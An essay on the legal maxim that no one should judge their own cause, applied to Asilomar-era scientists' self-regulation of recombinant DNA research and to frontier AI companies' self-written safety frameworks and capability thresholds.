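# No one should judge their own cause: the maxim nemo iudex in causa sua and self-regulation, from recombinant DNA to AI companies

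## What the maxim forbids, and when the law sets it aside

*Nemo iudex in causa sua* is a Latin maxim meaning "no one is judge in their own cause". Lawyers in common-law countries count it among the rules of natural justice, the basic standards of fair procedure that bind anyone who decides a dispute. A Roman imperial decree of 376 forbade people to decide their own cases. According to *Iudex in Propria Causa* (Yale, 1974), the earliest writers on English law held that a judgment needed a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge, and that nobody could properly be two of these at once.

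People also invoke the maxim outside the courts to object to self-regulation, in which those who carry out an activity also write its rules, apply them, or both. Critics used it against the molecular biologists who drew up safety rules for their own experiments after the Asilomar conference of 1975, and now use it against AI companies that write safety rules for their own models. The strength of the objection depends on what the maxim forbids in law, where judges and legislators set it aside fairly often.

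### Dr Bonham's Case

The leading English precedent, from 1610, concerns the licensing of doctors. A charter of Henry VIII, confirmed by Parliament, incorporated London's physicians as the College of Physicians. Anyone who practised medicine in the city or within seven miles of it without the College's licence was liable to a penalty of £5 for each month of practice. Each year the College elected four censors, who supervised London's physicians and could fine and imprison. Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, practised without a licence. The censors examined him, found his answers inadequate, fined him £5 and told him to stop. He kept practising, told them they had no authority over university doctors, and spent seven days in prison. He then sued for false imprisonment.

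Sir Edward Coke, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, found for Bonham. Two of the five judges sided with the College because they thought the king had a duty to protect his subjects' health and had delegated it to the physicians. Coke gave five reasons for the decision in *Dr. Bonham's Case*, most of them about the wording of the charter. The famous one is the fourth, that the censors "cannot be Judges, Ministers, and parties". They were judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because they took half of the forfeiture. Coke added that the common law could treat an Act of Parliament as void if it was "against Common right and reason", but that idea did not last in England. In the eighteenth century William Blackstone, the standard authority on English law, wrote that he knew of no power that could stop a Parliament determined to enact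 something unreasonable. An English statute can therefore make someone judge in their own cause if it is clear enough.

Retellings tend to omit that the College's half share was only of the £5 monthly forfeiture for unlicensed practice, and that Coke left some of the judging to the College. *The Royal College of Physicians of London* (Goodall, 1684) records that other fines the censors imposed did not belong to them. Coke read the charter as letting the censors fine and imprison people for practising medicine badly, but not for practising without a licence. Bad treatment might do slight or grave harm, so somebody had to weigh each case, and Coke accepted that the censors should. The precedent that critics of self-judging cite most therefore left a self-regulating profession in charge of malpractice.

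### Two reasons, and perhaps a third

Thomas Hobbes gave both of the standard reasons for the maxim in *Leviathan* (1651). The first is that people act for their own benefit, so nobody is fit to judge their own cause. The second is that even if someone were perfectly fit, fairness entitles each side to equal benefit, so if one party may judge, the other must be allowed to as well.

Someone who judges their own cause partly answers the worry about accuracy if they are scrupulous or if other people can check their results. However scrupulous they are, the worry about fairness remains, because the other party still has no equal say. James Madison, defending the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist* No. 10, made the argument from accuracy when he wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity".

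Hobbes also remarked that nobody can be obliged to trust an arbitrator who stands to gain. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017), a post on the legal blog Take Care, treats this lack of trust as a separate reason for the maxim. An official who shuts down an investigation into himself may know he is innocent, but outsiders then have no good way to find out.

### How far the rule spread

At its narrowest, the maxim bars judges from hearing lawsuits in which they are named parties. Courts extended it to judges with money at stake. In *Dimes v Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside rulings by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company in which he held shares. Nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. The Lords were concerned with the "appearance of labouring under" an interest, a phrase Daly highlights in *Administrative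 Law Values III*.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The mayor of an Ohio village had tried a man for possessing alcohol during Prohibition, and the mayor personally received $696.35 from the fees and costs he levied on offenders. The court held that a defendant's liberty or property could not depend on a judge with a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in deciding against him. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the money went to the town, not the mayor, and the Ohio courts thought he could stay impartial. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, and asked whether the arrangement would offer "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". The arrangement in *Ward* resembles that of the College of Physicians, whose share of the forfeiture presumably went to its treasury and not to the censors, as the Harvard law professor Vermeule (2012)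 observes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*.

The law extended the maxim furthest when it came to cover the appearance of bias, meaning circumstances in which a reasonable observer could doubt a judge's impartiality whether or not the judge is biased. This extension comes from *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), a decision of the King's Bench Division. After a collision between two motor vehicles, magistrates tried one of the owners, McCarthy, for dangerous driving. The magistrates' acting clerk belonged to the firm of solicitors suing McCarthy for damages over the same collision, and he withdrew with the magistrates while they considered their verdict. According to the case note *Clerk wrongly retired with Justices*, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Hewart, had no doubt that the magistrates meant nothing wrong. He still quashed the conviction, because justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly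 be seen to be done". English judges now ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. They are mostly concerned with unconscious bias, as the legal magazine The Justice Gap points out, so a judge's sincere belief in his own impartiality is no defence.

Meanwhile, the maxim had been extended by analogy from courts to rule-makers. Madison asked what legislators were "but advocates and parties to the causes which they determine". Vermeule calls this usage doubly and perhaps triply metaphorical, because voting on a law is not judging a case, a legislator's interest in it is usually indirect, and the "cause" may belong to a whole faction. Some modern lawyers object more specifically to one person both making and applying the law. Elias and Gowder (2025), in *Against Attorney General Self-Referral in Immigration Law*, attack the US Attorney General's power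 to take over pending immigration cases and decide them personally, which they think lets a single appointed official make law unchecked.

An argument against self-regulation does not need all of these steps. It does need to extend the maxim from a judge's own financial interest to an institution's, because a laboratory or company judges through staff who may not profit directly. *Ward* supports that extension. The argument needs to rely on the appearance of bias only when critics grant that the people involved are honest, as they often do. If the complaint is about writing rules rather than applying them, the argument also needs Madison's metaphor, which has weak legal support.

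The analogy is also imperfect because the censors and the Ohio mayor had a motive to be too harsh on the person in front of them, while a body that judges its own conduct has a motive to be too lenient. The people who bear the risk are usually absent, and Hobbes's argument from fairness works only if they count as the other party.

### Vermeule's objection

Vermeule thinks lawyers greatly overrate the maxim, which he calls "an exaggerated and misleading half-truth". His evidence comes from American public law. Many state legislators draw the boundaries of their own districts and set their own salaries. Judges rule on motions asking them to step aside for bias, and nobody can review a Supreme Court justice's ruling on such a motion. Agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and decide the cases.

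Vermeule rejects a defence of the maxim that limits it to its core, judges who are named parties or have money at stake. He replies that this would leave out *Bonham*, where the conflict of interest was institutional. Even the narrower maxim would have exceptions, because federal judges sometimes decide lawsuits about the pay of federal judges. He concludes that a violation of the maxim never settles whether an arrangement is bad. One has to ask whether the violation is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

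Some violations are unavoidable because no impartial judge exists. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overrule state courts on federal law. State officials feared that federal judges would enlarge their own power. Justice Joseph Story answered that the last word "must rest somewhere". If the federal courts did not have it, the state courts would be judges of their own jurisdiction instead. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has generalised the point, arguing that unless appeals go on for ever, some final body will always be ruling on the acceptability of its own view.

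In other cases the obstacle is political. An impartial body is conceivable, but the people it would restrain have to create it, and they can undo it. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the independent commission that drew the state's electoral districts.

Under the rule of necessity, an interested judge may decide a case when every available judge has the same interest. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges claimed that Congress had unconstitutionally cut their pay. Every judge who could hear the claim stood to gain from it, so the Supreme Court heard it. Vermeule doubts that this was necessary, since federal courts decline cases for all sorts of reasons and could have left the judges to seek a remedy through the political process. He thinks the better justification is that such suits protect the judiciary against retaliation by politicians.

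In other cases an impartial judge is available, but using one would mean giving up too much. Sometimes the problem is money, as when players at local tennis tournaments call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive. More often, Vermeule argues, impartiality competes with one of three other things.

Of the reasons for setting the maxim aside, expertise matters most for professions. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a state medical board had investigated a doctor and proposed to judge the charges itself. Vermeule likens the facts to *Bonham*, but this time the doctor lost. The Supreme Court reasoned that a ban on combining the roles "would bring down too many procedures designed, and working well". The two decisions are closer than they look, because Coke too had left bad medical practice to a specialist body.

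Members of Congress vote on their own pay so that they stay independent. Madison thought this "indecent," but the delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 also feared what would happen if the states paid them. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The last competing value is willingness to act, which Vermeule, borrowing from Hamilton, calls energy. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though they might be his own allies, because a quick pardon can end a rebellion while a legislature is still assembling.

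The law can let a self-interested judge decide and still guard against abuse. Vermeule uses the term "substitute protections" for safeguards that leave the decision where it is and change something else. Each house of Congress, for example, decides whether to expel its own members. A simple majority could use that power to throw out its opponents, so Madison proposed requiring a two-thirds vote, and the convention agreed.

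Much of this seems right, and it rules out applying the maxim without thought. But nearly all of Vermeule's examples come from government, where voters, a rival branch or a higher court can check a self-interested decision-maker. The case for letting a body judge its own cause is weaker when nobody elects it or reviews what it does.

### Replies

The Take Care post only partly answers Vermeule. It accepts that he makes valuable points about how the maxim's force varies with context, but argues that an official who fires his own investigator still violates the maxim.

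Other writers have disputed Vermeule's examples without setting out to refute him. He treats it as arguable that a president may pardon himself. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on the maxim in 1974 to conclude that a president cannot pardon himself, according to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. *Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (2019), by Leib and Shugerman, reaches much the same conclusion by treating the president as a kind of trustee, who owes loyalty to the public and so cannot validly use the pardon power for himself. That kind of argument leaves less room for weighing impartiality against energy.

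The challenge to *Withrow* is the most useful for self-regulation. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court disqualified a judge who, as a prosecutor years earlier, had approved seeking the death penalty against the man whose case was before him. The majority worried that he would be "psychologically wedded" to his earlier decision, in the paraphrase of the Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, and money played no part. A paper summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (2018) argues that the same rule should bar agency heads from judging cases they voted to bring. It adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, could work under this rule because the commissioners who approved a charge have often left by the time the case comes back for review. If that is correct, separating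 the roles burdens agencies much less than the *Withrow* court supposed, and the argument succeeds on Vermeule's own terms.

### Four questions

Vermeule's tests and the older case law suggest four questions to ask of any body accused of judging its own cause. The College of Physicians illustrates them.

1. Who writes the rule, who applies it, and who gains from the result? The king's charter laid down the licensing rule. The College applied it, and took half the forfeiture.
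2. Is an impartial judge available? For unlicensed practice, yes. The College could sue for the forfeiture in the ordinary courts, as in a case that Goodall reports, and it sued Bonham himself for £60.
3. What would separating the roles cost, in expertise, independence, delay or willingness to act? A court needs no medical knowledge to find out whether a man has a licence. It needs a fair amount to tell bad treatment from bad luck.
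4. What other protections exist? Bonham could sue for false imprisonment, though only after the College had locked him up.

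## Scientists setting their own rules: Asilomar and its critics

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew how dangerous this was. The first safety rules came largely from the scientists who wanted to do the experiments, and critics objected, in effect, that these scientists were judging their own cause.

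### The hazard and the moratorium

The worry began in the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that her teacher, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. He urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz gave it up. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*. After that, copying almost any gene became a serious possibility.

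On 26 July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The letter also called for an international meeting, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues described in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* as a meeting of "involved scientists".

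Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, calls it a two-year moratorium. The letter and the conference that lifted it were only seven months apart, so Dworkin was probably counting from the first public alarm in 1973.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University, attended and wrote a detailed account. Besides the organisers and their staff, he counted 134 scientists, 82 of them American, sixteen journalists, and four people the press called "lawyers". Three were law professors, and the fourth was married to one of the organisers.

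David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting. According to Yi, he ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and of military uses. Three days of slides and technical questions followed. When someone in the audience asked about policy, the chair ignored the question or told them to wait until Wednesday night. Yet one policy point, that scientists had to avoid outside control, came up repeatedly.

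On Wednesday night three of the lawyers each had twenty minutes to speak. Dworkin told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. This would have been elementary to lawyers, but he says it frightened the scientists. The organisers then spent most of the night drafting a statement, and several of them told him the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced it.

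Participants received the 2,500-word statement at 8:30 on Thursday morning. Discussion began at nine and had to end by noon. They voted on it provision by provision, while people proposed amendments from the floor too quickly for anyone to write them down. Those who asked for more time were told that the wording did not have to be perfect because this was not a "legal" document. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the group was being "railroaded". Shortly before noon, the group adopted the statement by an overwhelming majority. A set of safeguards for different kinds of experiment replaced the moratorium.

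In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's techniques, although both men had signed the July letter. Few of those voting knew about this financial interest. Yi reports that their co-author Robert Helling asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar and that Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen had already told Stanford's patent attorney that any money would go to the university and not to him. The Supreme Court did not accept a similar argument in *Ward*, where the fines went to the town and not to the mayor. But Cohen and Boyer were not among the organisers, and Berg, who was, had reservations about patenting academic work.

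### The NIH guidelines

The Asilomar statement was not binding. The organisers redrafted it and sent it to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of the country's biomedical research and had helped pay for the conference, and an NIH committee turned it into rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes the committee's members as mainly professional biomedical researchers. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, say that most members already used recombinant DNA or planned to, and that some of the committee's advisers had commercial interests in it. Critics saw an early draft of the rules, in the summer of 1975, as a retreat from Asilomar, and the committee had to reconsider it.

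NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They sorted experiments by supposed risk and matched each class to a level of physical containment, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. They also required researchers to use strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants. Private companies had no grants to lose, so the guidelines did not bind them.

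NIH therefore paid for the research, wrote its rules and enforced them. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw this as an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Roy Curtiss, who worked in the field, told an NIH hearing in 1976 that people might see the drafters as having a vested interest, and suggested consulting a much wider group.

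The best defence of the double role comes from the ethicist LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975. Walters concedes that separating funding from oversight has "theoretical advantages", but he thinks combining them worked, partly because control of funding gave NIH a real sanction. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980, NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. The committee also met in public and published its records, and in late 1978 NIH broadened its membership. In Vermeule's terms these are substitute protections. But the broader membership came more than two years after the rules, and Walters himself served three terms on the committee.

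Enforcement also depended on somebody noticing violations. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF, in a hurry to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory kept working with the resulting clones for a time after discovering the breach before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

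### The critics

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War, objected first. Its members sent the conference the *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, catalogued under Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues. They were insiders in one sense, since Jonathan Beckwith had helped isolate a single gene in 1969. They wrote that decisions of this kind "cannot be made without public participation".

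Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (1976) comes close to Coke's words about the College of Physicians when it asks why, if the experiments were on trial, the experimenters were allowed to act as "prosecutor, judge, and jury". It objects that research directors had a vested interest in their own work. It also objects, in a way closer to Hobbes's argument from fairness, that neither the technicians, who handled the bacteria and ran the greatest risk, nor the public, who ran some risk, had a say. In a letter to the NIH committee, Science for the People asked for local safety committees that would include technicians, students, clerical workers and custodians. It also wanted researchers to file a public statement of the hazards before they received NIH money.

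Dworkin says the organisers invited their opponents, who boycotted the meeting. He thinks they were shrewd to stay away, because a dissenting vote would have lent legitimacy to whatever the majority adopted. But the organisers did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist in the opponents' group, though they had considered it. He had proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research.

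The obvious reply to Science for the People is that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and stopped their own experiments. Dworkin gave them full credit for this, and found it hard to believe that any of the organisers was better off than if he had kept quiet. Their restraint is good evidence against plain self-dealing, but weaker evidence that they were disinterested, because it also served their wish to keep outsiders away. At the conference, Dworkin had advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control.

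Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University, wrote one of the standard histories of the dispute, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Yi places him among the writers who fault the conference for treating risk as a technical matter and leaving out ethical and social questions. Krimsky was blunter about self-regulation in a comment that Park and Thacher printed in 1977, writing that "academic science has become an industry" whose members compete for scarce federal money. He also thought the scientists' assurances of safety rested less on data than on assumption, analogy and extrapolation. If he was right, the scientists' interest was partly financial even without a patent, and they were using their authority as experts to cover gaps in the evidence.

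Susan Wright, who first raised the issue at the University of Michigan, where she taught, compares American and British policy in *Molecular Politics* (1994) and asks which interests shaped it. She thinks Asilomar mattered most for how it defined the problem. The participants treated it as a technical question about containing bacteria, which seemed to imply that biomedical researchers should be at the centre of any decision. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (online 2016), she says the issues were settled "through the exertion of social interests" and not by solving technical problems. Scientists were only one of those interests, alongside governments, multinational corporations and genetic engineering firms.

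Wright's argument fits the maxim less neatly than the charge that the scientists were prosecutor, judge and jury, because an impartial judge would not have cured the fault she describes if the scientists had still chosen the question. Her comparison with Britain also suggests that changing the judges would not have been enough. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives for laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, but commercial pressure and fear of foreign competition then brought the two policies back into line.

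Dworkin's objection is the most lawyerly of the four, and it does not require accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Scientists who decide what controls apply to scientists look like foxes guarding a chicken coop, and he writes that they are disqualified by "the ease of making the charge and the impossibility of defending against it". He is applying the courts' concern with the appearance of bias to rule-making. The argument may prove too much, because almost anyone who knows enough about a controversial technology to regulate it has some connection that an opponent could hold against them, and Dworkin does not say how strong the connection has to be to disqualify them.

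Dworkin has a better argument about expertise. Defenders of self-regulation say that only the scientists understood the experiments, and Vermeule accepts expertise as a reason for setting the maxim aside. Dworkin replies that the decision also involved economics, ethics and administration, in which the scientists had neither training nor much interest. He had watched them react to law "with fear, to language with contempt, and to ethics with tolerant disregard". Science for the People argued that the organisers also lacked some of the relevant scientific expertise. They knew molecular biology, but whether an escaped bacterium would survive and make people ill was a question for epidemiologists, microbial ecologists and public health specialists, and Science for the People says nobody consulted them.

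### Does a good outcome answer the objection?

The feared harms did not appear. Walters writes that recombinant DNA research turned out not to pose unique dangers, and that NIH relaxed its rules quickly in the early 1980s. He estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed research by two or three years at most. In hindsight, the scientists seem to have judged the physical danger better than their critics did. In 1976 Science for the People warned that gut bacteria carrying a working insulin gene would swiftly kill anyone they colonised. Two years later Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, made insulin in *E. coli*, and no such disaster followed. In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues take the history of the NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

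How much this outcome proves depends on which reason for the maxim we consider. If the concern is that people judge their own cases inaccurately, the outcome is some evidence in the scientists' favour, because biased judges should be too lenient and these rules seem to have been too strict. But the scientists were not solely responsible for the strictness, since the lawyers had frightened them at Asilomar and outside critics had attacked the weaker draft. The absence of accidents is also little evidence that the scientists judged well, because if the technique was safe all along, much looser rules would have done no harm either. Walters himself says that what scientists knew in 1973 or 1975 gave no firm basis for estimating the harm.

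If the worry is fairness, the outcome doesn't matter. Nobody had to show in *Dimes* that the judge's shares had swayed him, and people exposed to a risk without a say have the same complaint whether or not they fall ill. Dworkin took this view in 1978, when he noted that some of the promised benefits and none of the threatened harms had begun to emerge, but still objected. Someone who follows Vermeule would give the outcome more weight, but would also want to know what drawbacks a different judge would have had. The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives some idea of those drawbacks.

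### Cambridge, 1976 and 1977

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and in June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story on it. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with the university for years, learned of the story and called public hearings. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The city council imposed a moratorium and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

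Here too the sources disagree about the length and scope of the moratorium. Scheffler describes a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work, while Park and Thacher describe a six-month moratorium on only P3 and P4 experiments. The council acted in the summer of 1976 and the board reported in January 1977, so six months fits the dates better, unless the council began with three months and extended them.

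The city manager chose the board from residents with no personal or professional stake in the research. Park and Thacher list a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, a homemaker, an engineer and a university teacher (Krimsky). The first chairman, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months from NIH officials, eminent advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People.

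The city decided to let the research go ahead under tighter rules than NIH's. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that banned P4 experiments, made the NIH guidelines legally binding in the city and created a municipal committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Park and Thacher call the board's terms significantly stricter than NIH's, but Time's *DOOMSDAY* calls the city's standards "only slightly more strict", which seems closer to the truth for most laboratories.

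In its report, which Scheffler quotes, the board said that because of who its members were, the "empathy factor" never entered its deliberations. This was its term for the worry that Harvard and MIT would lose funds or that good researchers would leave. The board was assessing its own impartiality, so its claim deserves some caution. Still, it had no laboratory to protect, and it reached a workable decision on a technical subject within months. This weakens the claim that only the scientists could judge, but does not refute it, because the board started from rules that the scientists had written and relied on dissenting scientists to challenge the expert witnesses.

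Krimsky's place on the board is harder to judge. Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People when he joined, and as a member of the group by the 1980 hearings on the biotechnology company Biogen. He had no money at stake, and holding opinions on a subject does not usually disqualify a judge. But members of the group testified before the board, so he was weighing the evidence of his own allies. In the *Sussex Justices* case, the court quashed a conviction because the clerk's law firm had a conflict of interest. On Dworkin's test Krimsky should probably have stood down, since the charge against him is as easy to make as the one against the biologists. His presence did little damage in practice, since he was one of several members and the board allowed research that some residents wanted to ban. His later verdict that the board's report was "a statement against elitism and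 self-regulation" deserves more suspicion, because he was reviewing his own work.

The ordinance disrupted researchers' work. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it forbade work that was legal under NIH's rules, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT and elsewhere until their laboratory was finished. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delay, took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. The city's new health commissioner admitted that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but was not very sympathetic.

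The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. Its scientific advisers mainly wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, but an executive noted that in Cambridge "the battle" had already been fought, while the surrounding towns were uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and met angry residents and aldermen who would not give it a permit. After facing organised opposition in Boston as well, it moved to Cambridge in 1982. In California, by contrast, Genentech and its rival Cetus looked for towns that would leave them alone, so the Cambridge experience may not generalise.

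By then the city was no longer a disinterested judge, because a state law had limited taxes on residential property and Cambridge needed new sources of revenue. Biogen helped shape a revised ordinance in 1981, and persuaded the city to replace a full annual review of its permit with an inspection. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that Vellucci told him privately before a vote, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in Cambridge. When Biogen opened its pilot plant a year later, Vellucci joked that its treasurer was on his way to the city offices with the tax payments.

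## AI companies as judges of their own safety rules

The NIH guidelines never bound private companies, which now build nearly all of the most capable AI models. Since 2023 the leading companies have published their own rules, called safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular capabilities or risks in their models require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). METR is a nonprofit outside evaluator, meaning that it is separate from the companies and tests their models or checks their safety claims.

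### From threshold to safeguard

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires the company to act. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Staff test the model, and somebody in the company decides whether the results put it over the threshold. If they do, Anthropic applies safeguards, including filters on the model's use, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against model theft. OpenAI has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

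Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. It is more like telling bad medical treatment from bad luck than checking whether a doctor has a licence. Until October 2024 Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It then began asking for an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests might "miss emerging risks" or be too cautious.

The table shows who holds these powers under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The detail about Google DeepMind's internal body comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

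| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", a member of staff | The company | The company |
| Who decides whether a model meets a threshold? | The same two people | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company; an internal body approves the safety case before broad release |
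| Who can change the rules? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, advised by the same group | The company |
| Who checks from outside? | Reviewers whom the company selects and the trust approves, compulsory only in some cases | Experts whom the company consults | Outside parties, where Google DeepMind thinks it appropriate or a rule requires it |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help choose its directors. The trust is a limited check because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Google DeepMind has no equivalent. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company's framework because it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

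Anthropic has strict conflict-of-interest rules for its outside reviewers. Neither a reviewer nor the reviewer's superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. A court would expect much the same of a judge. But the reviewers only comment, while the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer "make the ultimate determination". The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder of the company, and neither he nor the chief executive could serve as a reviewer under these rules.

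### A withdrawn promise

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with two lists: measures it plans to take regardless of what others do, and more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

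Anthropic said the change responded to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic mostly replaced the promise with disclosure, and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can use these reports to signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told Time he was worried that danger could now build up gradually, with no single point at which anyone would sound the alarm. OpenAI had already dropped a commitment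 in April 2025 not to release any model it rated above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split, with some praising OpenAI for clearer risk categories.

Anthropic's reason is serious, and Vermeule would probably accept that keeping the rule here might do more harm than good. But every developer can say the same about the others. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough for its stricter commitments to apply again.

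### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The best-documented case of a company applying its own threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that new capabilities will arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold, in the version in force since July 2026, is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the faster progress, so that further acceleration seems likely.

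Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in scale. Because the growth compounds, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic redrafted this definition twice in the months before it had to apply it. The February wording could have meant a doubling of either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April the company ruled out the second reading. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold increase in research labour, rather than a twofold one, because progress also depends on computing power. In July Anthropic added that a steady rate of progress would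 not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

In both changes, Anthropic chose the reading of the threshold that is harder to reach. Both are reasonable, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. But Anthropic was clarifying the rule in its own favour while finding it harder to show that it was below the threshold. In February it had admitted that showing it had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report cited a staff survey that provided little information about the overall risk.

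In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic also said it had not met the threshold for the speed of research, but SiliconANGLE noted that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

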